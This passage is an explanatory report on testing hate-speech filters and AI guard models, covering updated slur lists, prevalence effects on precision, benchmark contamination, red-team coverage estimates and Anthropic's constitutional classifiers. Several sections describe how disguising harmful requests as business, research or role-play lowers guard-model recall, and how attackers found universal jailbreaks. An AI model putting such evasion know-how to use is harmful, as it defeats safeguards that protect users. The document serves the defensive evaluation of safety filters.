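Ali and colleagues tested the lists on tweets from 2016 and 2017. The benefit of the longer list depended on the classifier. With it, a random forest caught 93% of hateful tweets, up from 74%, and its precision rose from 74% to 86%. A support vector machine also became more precise, but the share of hateful tweets it caught fell from 77% to 70%. Because the tweets were old, these results don't show whether an updated list catches words that appeared later.

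As further evidence that language had changed, the researchers report that older classifiers were 90% accurate on their original data but only 76% accurate on these tweets. But the two datasets came out within about a year of each other, and their creators collected and labelled them differently. Those differences could explain the drop without any change in language.

A more relevant test used 76,378 random tweets from 2021 and 2022. A BERT-based filter with the updated list flagged 663, and an existing filter, Moderate Hate Speech, flagged 678. They disagreed on 145 tweets, of which 65 were flagged only by the new filter and 80 only by the existing one. Most of the 65 contained newer terms such as "karen", but one was "typical sigma behavior", which few people would call hate speech. The 80 included a tweet with the insult "halfwits", which wasn't on the list. Nobody labelled the other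 tweets, so neither filter's recall is known.

People can also fool the procedure. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan tried to sabotage Perspective by replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "Google" and "Skype". Ali and colleagues argue that their method would expose such a campaign, because the names would start appearing where slurs usually do. This is plausible, but a keyword filter that then blocked "Google" would do what the campaigners wanted. It is best to treat the method's output as a list of words to test both as slurs and in their ordinary meanings.

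#### Comparing periods and communities

*Making FETCH! Happen* describes a related method that makes separate word embeddings from two datasets and looks for the words whose embeddings differ most. If one dataset comes from an extremist forum and the other from ordinary conversation, a word with very different neighbours in each may have a hidden meaning.

Franzese and colleagues looked for changes over a much longer period. They started with 21,263 entries from nine word lists. They kept words that had both a neutral and an offensive meaning and appeared in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. After further filtering, they asked two Gemini 3 models to judge the remaining 522 words, first as a linguist of the early twentieth century and then as a modern one. Words judged hateful in only one role became candidates for such a change.

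On average, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and selected the 23 words that both models had suggested at least once. They checked these by hand and kept 19, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". The method helps find old words that need testing in both meanings, but it can't discover a new slur because every candidate was already on an existing list.

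### Lists kept by platforms and affected groups

Companies also keep their own lists. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes how regional teams study a word's local use and collect at least 50 posts or comments containing it before a policy team decides whether to ban it. Meta also asks civil society groups for suggestions and reviews the lists annually. Requiring 50 examples protects against hasty bans, but Meta cannot list a slur until it is already circulating.

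Platforms can be slow to add new slurs to their lists. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, considered one example in its 2025 decision *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. The word spread during Kenya's 2022 elections as an insult to voters from the Kikuyu ethnic group, but Meta didn't add it to its list until January 2024. By then, many Kenyans were using it for anyone who followed a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity.

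In early 2025, Meta's software removed a comment that used the word to mock a politician's supporters, and a human moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta took the word off its slur list that July, after the Board had asked about it. It restored the comment five months after the user posted it. The Board concluded that the word should not have counted as a slur when the comment was posted, and arguably not when Meta first listed it.

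If a tester had used that moderator's decision as a label, the test would have penalized a filter for correctly allowing the comment. An annual review might not have prevented this, because the word had been on the list for only about a year when Meta removed the comment. The Oversight Board had already urged Meta to speed up its reviews in countries holding elections in 2023 and early 2024, and to remove terms it had listed by mistake.

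### Which route is quickest, and which makes the most mistakes?

User reports can be the quickest source because a single offended reader can file one. A report can arrive within minutes, as on Yahoo Answers. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would rely more on reports and less on automatic detection for hateful content, except in countries in crisis. However, users usually report a whole post without identifying the word that made it offensive.

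Language models can search large collections quickly, but they produce many false leads. *Making FETCH! Happen* gave several systems a fifth of the known dogwhistles in a collection of 7 million tweets and measured how many of the others they found. One system used a small Llama model to list the dogwhistles in tweets similar to those containing the known terms. It found 60% of the remaining terms, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. About 10% of a more selective system's suggestions were correct, but it found only 1.5% of the remaining terms.

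These precision figures are probably too low, because the test counted a suggestion as correct only if it was already in a published glossary, so a new dogwhistle would have been marked wrong. Recent terms were harder to find than established ones. One example was "jogger", which racists began using as a code word for Black people in 2020. This 2024 study used small models, so current ones may do better.

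| Route | What causes the delay | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing word use | Enough people must use the word for its embedding to be reliable | Suggesting harmless words that appear in similar sentences |
| Asking a language model | Little, if the surrounding text reveals the meaning | Long lists of false leads, and a preference for older terms |
| Platform lists | Collecting examples and getting a policy decision | Keeping a word after its meaning has changed |
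| Affected groups | Someone must ask them, or they must have a way to report | Missing terms used only where outsiders cannot see them |
| User reports | A moderator must work out which word caused the complaint | Rejecting a valid report because the word is unfamiliar |

The quick routes are good for collecting candidates, but members of the affected group can usually better judge what a word means now. Even they can disagree, as in the Kenyan case. In June 2024, Kenya's official agency for social cohesion called the word hurtful and dehumanising, while a national coalition on free expression did not consider it hate speech.

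### Should anyone publish the new terms?

A public list of new slurs lets outsiders find mistakes and lets smaller companies test their filters without repeating the research. It also tells people who want to evade moderation which words to stop using, so the newest entries may become less useful faster as the list circulates more widely.

Publishing a test's terms can also make its results less reliable. *Making FETCH! Happen* acknowledges that its language models may have seen the dogwhistle glossary during training, which would make them look better at discovering terms than they are. It also warns that software for finding hidden meanings could expose coded language that activists or marginalised groups use to protect themselves.

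Meta has avoided publishing the slurs it bans because the words can demean and intimidate readers. As a result, users can't check in advance whether a word is banned, and researchers can't easily spot an outdated entry. Franzese and colleagues printed their 19 words in full, arguing that moderation tools need such documentation even though it could be misused. Printing words that have been in dictionaries for years adds little risk.

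They also published each word's neutral and offensive definitions, 117 in all. Including definitions is safer than publishing a bare list, which a developer might paste into a keyword filter, blocking every mention of snowflakes. When terms are only weeks old, a tester has more reason to keep the test sentences private, share them with vetted researchers who can check the labels, and publish them once the terms are widely known.

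## How much does a filter's score depend on where the test data came from?

The same filter can look good on one collection of texts and nearly useless on another. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) ran their Polish classifier of the same name on several collections at one fixed setting. It wrongly flagged 5.5% of ordinary safe texts, but 11%, 36%, 58% and 86% of the harmless texts in four public test sets. The 58% came from a Polish version of HateCheck, whose harmless texts deliberately resemble hate. The 86% came from posts that moderators of a Polish social network had left up, many of them full of swearing and insults. The sets define "harmless" differently, so no single false positive rate describes the filter.

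### One day of ordinary tweets

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared research test sets with what people post on Twitter. They started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After dropping retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, or 240,000 in all. Three trained people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

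The researchers then tested Perspective, two small language models and the most downloaded open-source hate classifiers for each language. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on a pool of academic hate-speech datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets. Perspective's results show how this varied by language:

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
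|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | not available | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |

On HateCheck, Perspective seems to work about equally well in every language. On real tweets, it scored more than three times as high in French as in English. The best model for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English is an exception, scoring as low as Arabic even though researchers have labelled far more English data.

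These figures are uncertain because hateful tweets were so rare. The Kenyan sample had only 31.

### How much of the drop is due to prevalence?

Suppose a filter catches 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 20,000 tweets with HateDay's average prevalence, 140 are hateful. The filter catches 126 of them and wrongly flags about 199 others, so its precision is 126 ÷ 325, or 39%. In the corpus that 20 adversarial testers wrote, 54% of the texts were hateful. In 20,000 texts with that mix, the same filter catches 9,720 and wrongly flags 92, so its precision is 99%.

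The general rule is:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence))

A filter's precision can fall sharply when hateful texts are rarer in the test data, even if its error rates stay the same. About 69% of the English HateCheck texts are hateful. If a filter has 87% precision on such a set, the same recall and false positive rate would give it about 2% precision at HateDay's prevalence.

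Average precision depends on prevalence in a similar way. A filter that ranked texts at random would score about 69% on English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The fall from 87.2% to 9.4% is therefore not by itself evidence that filters are worse at separating hateful from harmless texts on HateDay. They could even be better at it there, since most random tweets are plainly harmless, while HateCheck's harmless texts are less obviously so.

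### What prevalence leaves unexplained

The calculation assumes the filter's recall and false positive rate, and real filters did much worse. The filter in the example flags 1.6% of all tweets and catches 90% of the hate. Tonneau and colleagues found that moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day in English. The rarity of hate can't explain the difference, because neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on it.

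One cause is that the filters confused hateful tweets with offensive ones, such as insults unrelated to the target's group. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. How serious this is depends on the policy, since a company that wants to block all abuse would want to catch many of these tweets.

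Academic datasets also cover different targets from real hate speech. Hate aimed at political groups made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample, but researchers have seldom collected it. Filters scored higher where the academic datasets' targets matched the real ones more closely (a correlation of 0.76), whereas the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 12 languages and countries. The scores also depend on the policy's definition of hate speech. *HateDay* counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but many definitions don't protect supporters of a political party.

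The filters also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate, and they tended to miss tweets on which the labellers had disagreed.

Scores can differ widely between filters even when prevalence is fixed. On the Nigerian tweets in *HateDay*, Perspective scored 8.6% and a classifier trained on Nigerian data scored 30.9%. The Nigerian classifier had some advantage because *HateDay*'s labelling instructions drew partly on the definition used to train it.

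All these models date from August 2024 or earlier, and the two language models were small. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a later test that included GPT-5.1 and used representative samples. GPT-5.1 returned verdicts instead of scores, so the researchers measured its precision and recall, which can't be compared directly with *HateDay*'s average precision. Tweets are also a poor guide to how a filter would handle chatbot prompts.

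### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a similar comparison of ten guard models, using 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and many of them presented a harmful request as routine business or research and avoided openly harmful words.

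Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may be the cause and argues that buyers should judge guard models mainly by how well they handle new prompts.

The two sets have very different mixes, however. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A filter that passes nearly everything gets those 500 right and then appears to collapse on the new set. Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate recall for each set:

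| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Llama Guard 3's 26-point gap disappears because the filter missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new prompts, catching only about a third of the harmful ones, compared with nine in ten in the public set.

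Granite Guardian 3.2's small gap between the two test sets is less impressive than it looks, because a filter can score similarly on both simply by having the same fault on both. The model labeled only 12.5% of harmful prompts safe, but Young's program marked about half of its answers to harmful prompts wrong. Most of those errors were apparently answers with no verdict that the program could read. In about 11% of cases, the model replied to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

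### Was it contamination?

Young didn't examine the models' training data and acknowledges that the gap could have other causes.

Chance does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop, which is far larger than the margin of error of about eight points on 145 prompts. But the new prompts came from one study and rely on a few kinds of framing, so they may be less varied than you would expect from 145 prompts.

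Different policies could explain part of it. One published example is a question about what protects an organisation against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), which many policies would allow. The labellers agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but the guard models' developers might not have agreed with them. Even if a quarter of the new "harmful" prompts were acceptable under Qwen3Guard's policy and it passed all of them, its recall on the rest would still be below 50%.

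A mismatch between a filter's purpose and the test can have a larger effect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a ProtectAI detector trained to spot prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to hijack a model. It caught none of the ordinary harmful requests. Switching from a test of prompt injection to one of harmful requests could therefore ruin its score, even without contamination.

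Harder prompts are a more likely explanation. Górski and colleagues tested this with a translated dataset in which some requests are plain and others are disguised as role-play or fiction. The proportion of harmful prompts is similar in both groups. Bielik Guard, another Polish filter, caught 43.8% of the plain harmful requests and 33.1% of the disguised ones, and the researchers found none of the prompts in its training data. So disguise can lower recall without any contamination, though Bielik Guard's drop is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's.

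#### What do copied test items do to a score?

Górski and colleagues also found extreme contamination in one benchmark, where 899 of the 900 texts were in Baszta's training data. Baszta's F1 was 0.997 on that benchmark, but between 0.56 and 0.67 on four others after the researchers removed any copies of training texts. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because the four contain different kinds of text, but the researchers were right to discard the 0.997.

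Partial overlap between training and test data can have little effect on a filter's score. Oblakov and colleagues found that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0 overlapped with their guard model's training data. When they removed the 199 exact matches, F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. A much stricter cut, which removed a fifth of the prompts, lowered F1 only to 0.809. But their search could not find translated or disguised copies, and removing copies from a test doesn't undo whatever the model learned from them.

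#### An experiment that would separate the causes

For each public prompt, a tester could write a new one that asks for the same kind of harm, uses the same kind of disguise and breaks the same rule. People who don't know which prompts are new would check that the two prompts in each pair are equally hard. If a filter did worse on the new prompts, the likely reason would be its familiarity with the public ones. The tester could then put the old requests into the new business framing to measure the effect of disguise.

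*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes GSM1K, a new school mathematics test that Scale AI matched in style and difficulty to a popular public one. Some leading models did about equally well on both tests, while certain Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new one. Exposure to a public test therefore seems to help some models much more than others.

A more direct method is to train two copies of the same model, one with the test items and one without. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such an experiment with six reasoning benchmarks. Including every benchmark three times in the training data raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. A gain of that size could easily change which model ranks first, but we can't use it to estimate how much contamination would raise a guard model's score, because it comes from a different task.

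No published study appears to have done either experiment on the guard models that Young tested. Two studies from 2026 partly address the question using other filters. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a language model reworded artificial conversations without changing their labels or structure. Only one of the trained detectors kept exactly the same score, so the others were at least somewhat sensitive to the original wording.

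Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read prompts from 18 datasets. He tested some classifiers on unseen prompts from the datasets they had trained on, and others on a dataset left out of training entirely. He measured the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 on unseen prompts from familiar datasets and 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets. Across four language models, AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on unfamiliar datasets.

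The classifiers had learned what each dataset looks like. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those was enough to label the prompt correctly. The problem also affected mixed datasets. On one that was half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left it out of training. Memorised test items are an unlikely explanation, because the classifiers had not trained on the test prompts in either version.

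A filter can have a large advantage on test data from the same source as its training data, even after the developer removes every item that appears in both. Machlovi and colleagues trained a guard model on part of GuardEval and report a macro F1 of 0.83 on the benchmark, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's filter and 0.61 for Llama Guard. Some of that lead probably comes from training on examples with the benchmark's style and labels.

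The most plausible explanation for Qwen3Guard's scores is a combination of harder prompts and familiarity with the style of public jailbreak collections. There is no direct evidence that it memorised particular prompts.

### When do two sources rank filters alike?

Filters that do badly on one test set often do badly on another, but the best filter often differs. For the 15 guard models that Oblakov and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between scores on Aegis-2.0 prompts and on ToxicChat is 0.47. Without the three Llama Guard models, which came last on both, it drops to −0.06, so the order of the other 12 on one set does not predict their order on the other. In *Hatevolution*, much of the agreement between results on fixed tests and on dated posts also came from weak models.

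The rankings agree much more closely when the test sets contain the same requests. Oblakov and colleagues also tested the models on English and Russian versions of the same 4,417 prompt-injection attacks. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.88 for all 15 models and still 0.77 without the three Llama Guards.

A test can identify the best filter even if its scores are far too high. *HateDay* compares four systems in each language: Perspective, the two language models and the best open-source classifier. In all six languages that HateCheck covers, the same system came first on HateCheck and on the random tweets. The top system on the academic datasets came first on the tweets in only four of eight languages. HateCheck's results matched partly because Perspective came first in five of the six languages, and its rankings below first place were less reliable. In English and Spanish,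 the open-source classifier came last on HateCheck but second on the tweets.

A change in the share of harmful texts can reverse the ranking of two filters if one catches more harmful texts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. Suppose filter A catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while filter B catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.5%. If half the texts are harmful, A has an F1 of 0.92 and B has 0.75. If 1% are harmful, A has 0.26 and B has 0.57. If one filter has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate, a change in prevalence alone cannot reverse the ranking.

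This helps in interpreting a reversal among Polish filters. For *Bielik Guard* (2026), the filter's developers ran it and several competitors on 3,000 random prompts that people had typed to Polish chatbots. People judged each filter's flags under that filter's own policy. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Really harmful | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
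| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |

The filters found almost the same number of harmful prompts, though not necessarily the same ones, and differed mainly in how many harmless users they would have blocked. Górski and colleagues then tested the same three filters on a translated public set in which 43.7% of the prompts were harmful, and their ranking changed. HerBERT-PL-Guard scored highest with an F1 of 0.82, followed by Qwen3Guard at 0.77 and Bielik Guard at 0.48.

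Górski and colleagues attribute the reversal to the higher share of harmful prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the public set HerBERT-PL-Guard had higher recall than Bielik Guard and a lower false positive rate (7% compared with 20%). The labels also changed, from each filter's own policy to a scheme close to the one HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained on. And Bielik Guard ran at its default threshold on the real prompts but at a fitted one on the public set. To find out which change mattered most, someone would have to run all three filters on both sets with the same thresholds and have people label both sets under one policy.

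## How can the sources be combined in one test?

A tester can use every source in one test by giving each its own part, with its own labels and its own score. Take an imagined general-purpose chatbot that receives a million English prompts a week. Its maker has a written policy with eight categories of harm and wants to test the filter that checks users' prompts. A small team could build and maintain this test:

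| Part | Size | Who labels it | What it measures | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 20,000 prompts from the past month | Two trained reviewers, plus a third where they disagree | False positive rate, precision, prevalence and (roughly) recall | Every three months |
| Adversarial prompts | 1,000 prompts by 50 testers | Two subject specialists who did not write them | Recall under attack, by type of attack | After each retraining of the filter, and at least every six months |
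| Human-verified abuse | 2,400 prompts, 300 per category | Moderators, then three reviewers using the current policy | Recall in each category | A quarter of the items every three months |
| Matched pairs | 600 pairs covering 150 coded terms | Five members of the group each term targets | Share of pairs with both verdicts right | New terms monthly, with a check of old meanings every six months |

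Only the random part shows how the filter treats ordinary users. If 1% of its 20,000 prompts are harmful, it contains about 200 harmful prompts and 19,800 harmless ones. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts, the margin of error on that rate is only 0.14 percentage points. Recall is less certain. If the filter catches 80% of the 200 harmful prompts, the margin is nearly six points. At the rate OpenAI found in its own traffic, the 20,000 prompts would include only three or four hateful threats. If two reviewers each spent twenty seconds on every prompt, they would need about 220 hours in total.

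The abuse part covers the rarer categories. Its prompts come from user reports, outside complaints and moderators' searches of old traffic. It should exclude prompts that were found only because the filter flagged them, since the filter would catch nearly all of them again.

For the adversarial part, the 50 testers attack several filters, including the strongest available. The maker keeps a random sample of everything the testers write, including failed attempts. The testers should spend some of their time working without an assigned topic. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, points out that benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, so they cannot reveal new ones.

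Each matched pair uses a coded term once harmfully and once harmlessly. For "gammon", one prompt might ask for a message threatening "the gammons next door" and the other for a recipe using leftover gammon. A filter that correctly classifies 90% of the harmful prompts and 90% of the harmless ones may get both prompts right in as few as 80% of the pairs. Its results on the four pairs for one term will also tend to be similar, so the margin of error should be based on the 150 terms rather than the 600 pairs.

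### Why not average the parts?

Suppose a test has 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, and a filter gets 99% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right. It gets 891 + 40 = 931 of the 1,000 items right, or about 93%. A second filter that gets 97% of the easy items and 58% of the hard ones right also scores 931. The overall score doesn't show that the first filter is much weaker on hard items or that the second makes three times as many mistakes on easy ones.

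The average also depends on how many items of each kind the tester collected. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the first filter would average 69.5% and the second 77.5%. In the imagined test, random prompts outnumber the other items so heavily that a filter that flagged nothing would be right on about 83% of all items.

MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, has drafted a jailbreak benchmark that keeps a system's safety results under normal conditions separate from those under attack. The benchmark reports the gap between the two.

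Some buyers will still want a single number. Artificial Analysis calculates its Safety Index as a weighted average of two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests than on answering harmless ones. This is reasonable if the weights reflect a stated preference and both rates appear beside the result.

### What does a clean result prove?

If the filter catches all 300 prompts in one category, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. For a filter that misses a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of no misses in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when:

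*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a filter misses none of 300 prompts, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no higher than about 1%. With no misses, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation works only if the prompts are drawn independently from the kind of text the tester wants to know about. For the abuse part, that text is abuse that someone noticed and moderators confirmed.

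Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to calculate how much a clean result should change someone's mind. In Kaur's example, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, multiplies the odds in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than ordinary prompts, but only if their success depends on how good the system is. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the weak system fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the strong one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 of those prompts without the system failing to provide the same evidence.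 But if the campaign would break even a strong system 85% of the time, one failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The chatbot's maker can check whether the testers' success depends on the system's quality by having them attack one filter it knows to be weak and another it knows to be strong.

### Have the testers found most kinds of attack?

Suppose the testers produce 200 successful attacks, and specialists sort them by type. Twenty common types account for 170 attacks, and each of the other 30 attacks is the only one of its type. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type:

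types seen exactly once ÷ all successful attacks = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

This is because if nobody had yet found one of the 200 attacks, picked at random, it would be of a new type only when none of the other 199 were of that type. That is true of 30 of the 200 attacks.

The estimate is rough with only 200 attacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on its error for independent draws. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 36 percentage points for 200 attacks, and reducing it to five points would take about 10,300. The actual error will often be smaller, because the bound holds for every possible mix of types.

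A bigger problem is that the formula assumes each attack is drawn independently from the same pool, but testers learn from their successes. If everyone who found one of the 30 unique attacks submitted a second version of it, no type would have exactly one example and the estimate would drop to zero, even though just as many types would remain undiscovered. A bonus for originality tends to raise the estimate, because it steers testers away from types they already know. The specialists' sorting also affects the estimate, since dividing attacks into narrower types creates more types that occur only once.

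A partial remedy is to count the types that only one tester found, even if that tester submitted many versions. The maker can then bring in new testers and compare the estimate with the share of new types they find.

The estimate is established in software testing. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to other software to find faults. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to reports from people trying out software before release. They stress that what it measures depends on who does the sampling. If ordinary users supply the reports, it estimates how likely the next user is to meet an unknown fault. By the same logic, a figure from paid red-teamers estimates what similar red-teamers would find, not what criminals or ordinary users would. The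 data must also include repeated finds of the same fault, so a list with one entry per fault is not enough.

No published study of language-model red-teaming appears to use the Good-Turing estimate. The closest measures are in *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming tool that scores how evenly its finds are spread across categories. One score is the chance that two randomly chosen finds belong to different categories. It shows whether an attacker relies on a single trick, but because the categories are fixed in advance, it cannot estimate how many types nobody has thought of.

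Ecologists often stop collecting once they estimate that their coverage has passed a set level, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Red-teamers could, for example, continue until they estimate that fewer than 5% of successful attacks are of a new type, but they should check that estimate against what new testers find before they stop.

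### A real case: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them mainly on synthetic data. Staff wrote a "constitution" listing forbidden and permitted kinds of content. A language model then wrote examples of each, and further processing translated, reworded and disguised them. Contractors supplied extra harmless texts, so the company did not need production traffic for these. It stress-tested the classifiers with human attackers and used production traffic to measure how many ordinary conversations the classifiers would block.

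Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. The results for three of the systems were:

| | 2025 prototype | Later 2025 version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack test** | 405 people invited, over 3,000 hours | 5,681 stored jailbreak attempts | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| **Result** | None of 113 reports got all ten target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave | Over 95% refused | One serious weakness found |
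| **Production traffic refused** | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% |

Results from one of the two 2025 systems can't be attributed to the other. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused 44% of traffic, far too much for a public service. The later version refused few ordinary conversations (an increase of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000), but those attackers never tested it. Cunningham and colleagues solved this problem by measuring both attacks and production refusals on the same 2026 system.

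Some refusals are correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful blocking. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison they list a rate of only 0.073% for the previous-generation system. The improvement may therefore be much smaller than a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The evidence on attacks is also weaker than the hours of testing would suggest. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous-generation system and one in 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system, so the rate for the newer system was almost four times lower. But if the systems were equally easy to break and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance that no more than one of the 14 weaknesses would be found in the newer system.

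The results also depended on who the attackers were. For an intermediate version, nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all the target questions. Experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How should a tester choose the prompts?

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, set out four criteria based on tests of chatbots at Singapore's government technology agency. Prompts should be:

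- **Meaningful:** they resemble what users would write, and each clearly targets one risk.
- **Diverse:** they vary in content, form and source, and include questions, tasks and statements.
- **Contextualised:** they reflect local language, culture and law. The agency's prompts include Singlish, the local form of English.
- **Incrementally complex:** they range from direct requests to sophisticated attacks.

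The agency wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones, or 21 versions of each. These don't provide as much evidence as 33,600 separate prompts, because a filter that catches one version is likely to catch others. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts as:

total ÷ (1 + (versions per prompt − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* measures how similarly the filter treats versions of the same prompt, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated prompts) to 1 (always the same). If *r* is 0.5, the 33,600 versions count as about 3,050 independent prompts. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating the number of original prompts and templates when a test includes many variations.

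MLCommons buys the prompts for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. It invited six organisations to submit full proposals and chose three as its main suppliers. Each wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over 12 categories of harm and two kinds of imagined user. One kind asks for harmful help directly, and the other knows a few simple ways around safeguards.

The contracts required new prompts, although suppliers could produce variations of their own originals. Suppliers also had to disclose any use of a language model. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* describes how one supplier's experts first wrote 200 example prompts, after which the company delivered weekly batches for MLCommons to review. Fifteen volunteers also checked samples of the prompts for realism.

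AILuminate's prompts come from several suppliers, so one company's style is less likely to dominate the test. But all the prompts are meant to obtain harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would get the top grade. The test also leaves out expert attackers who adapt to a system's responses. Anyone using the prompts to test a filter would have to relabel them, because MLCommons' rules are for judging the chatbot's answers, not the prompts.

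### Keeping the test fair as it ages

Developers will improve a filter using whatever test items they can see, so part of the test has to stay hidden. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons had its suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed. It then split them at random into a practice test and a hidden official test, each with 12,000 prompts. A system should therefore score about the same on both. If about 2% of its answers break the rules, chance will seldom produce a gap of more than 0.35 percentage points. A larger gap in favour of the practice test suggests that the developer tuned the system to it.

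This check fails if variations of one original prompt end up in both tests, because practising on one would help with the others. The maker of the imagined chatbot should put all versions of a prompt in the same test, and do the same with all pairs for a coded term and all prompts by one tester. Cunningham and colleagues followed the last rule by building their stored test of about 7,000 conversations only from attackers whose work had never gone into training. They then used the same test to choose the weights for combining two classifiers, which slightly favours the combination. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect was probably small, but choosing the weights on a separate set would have avoided it.

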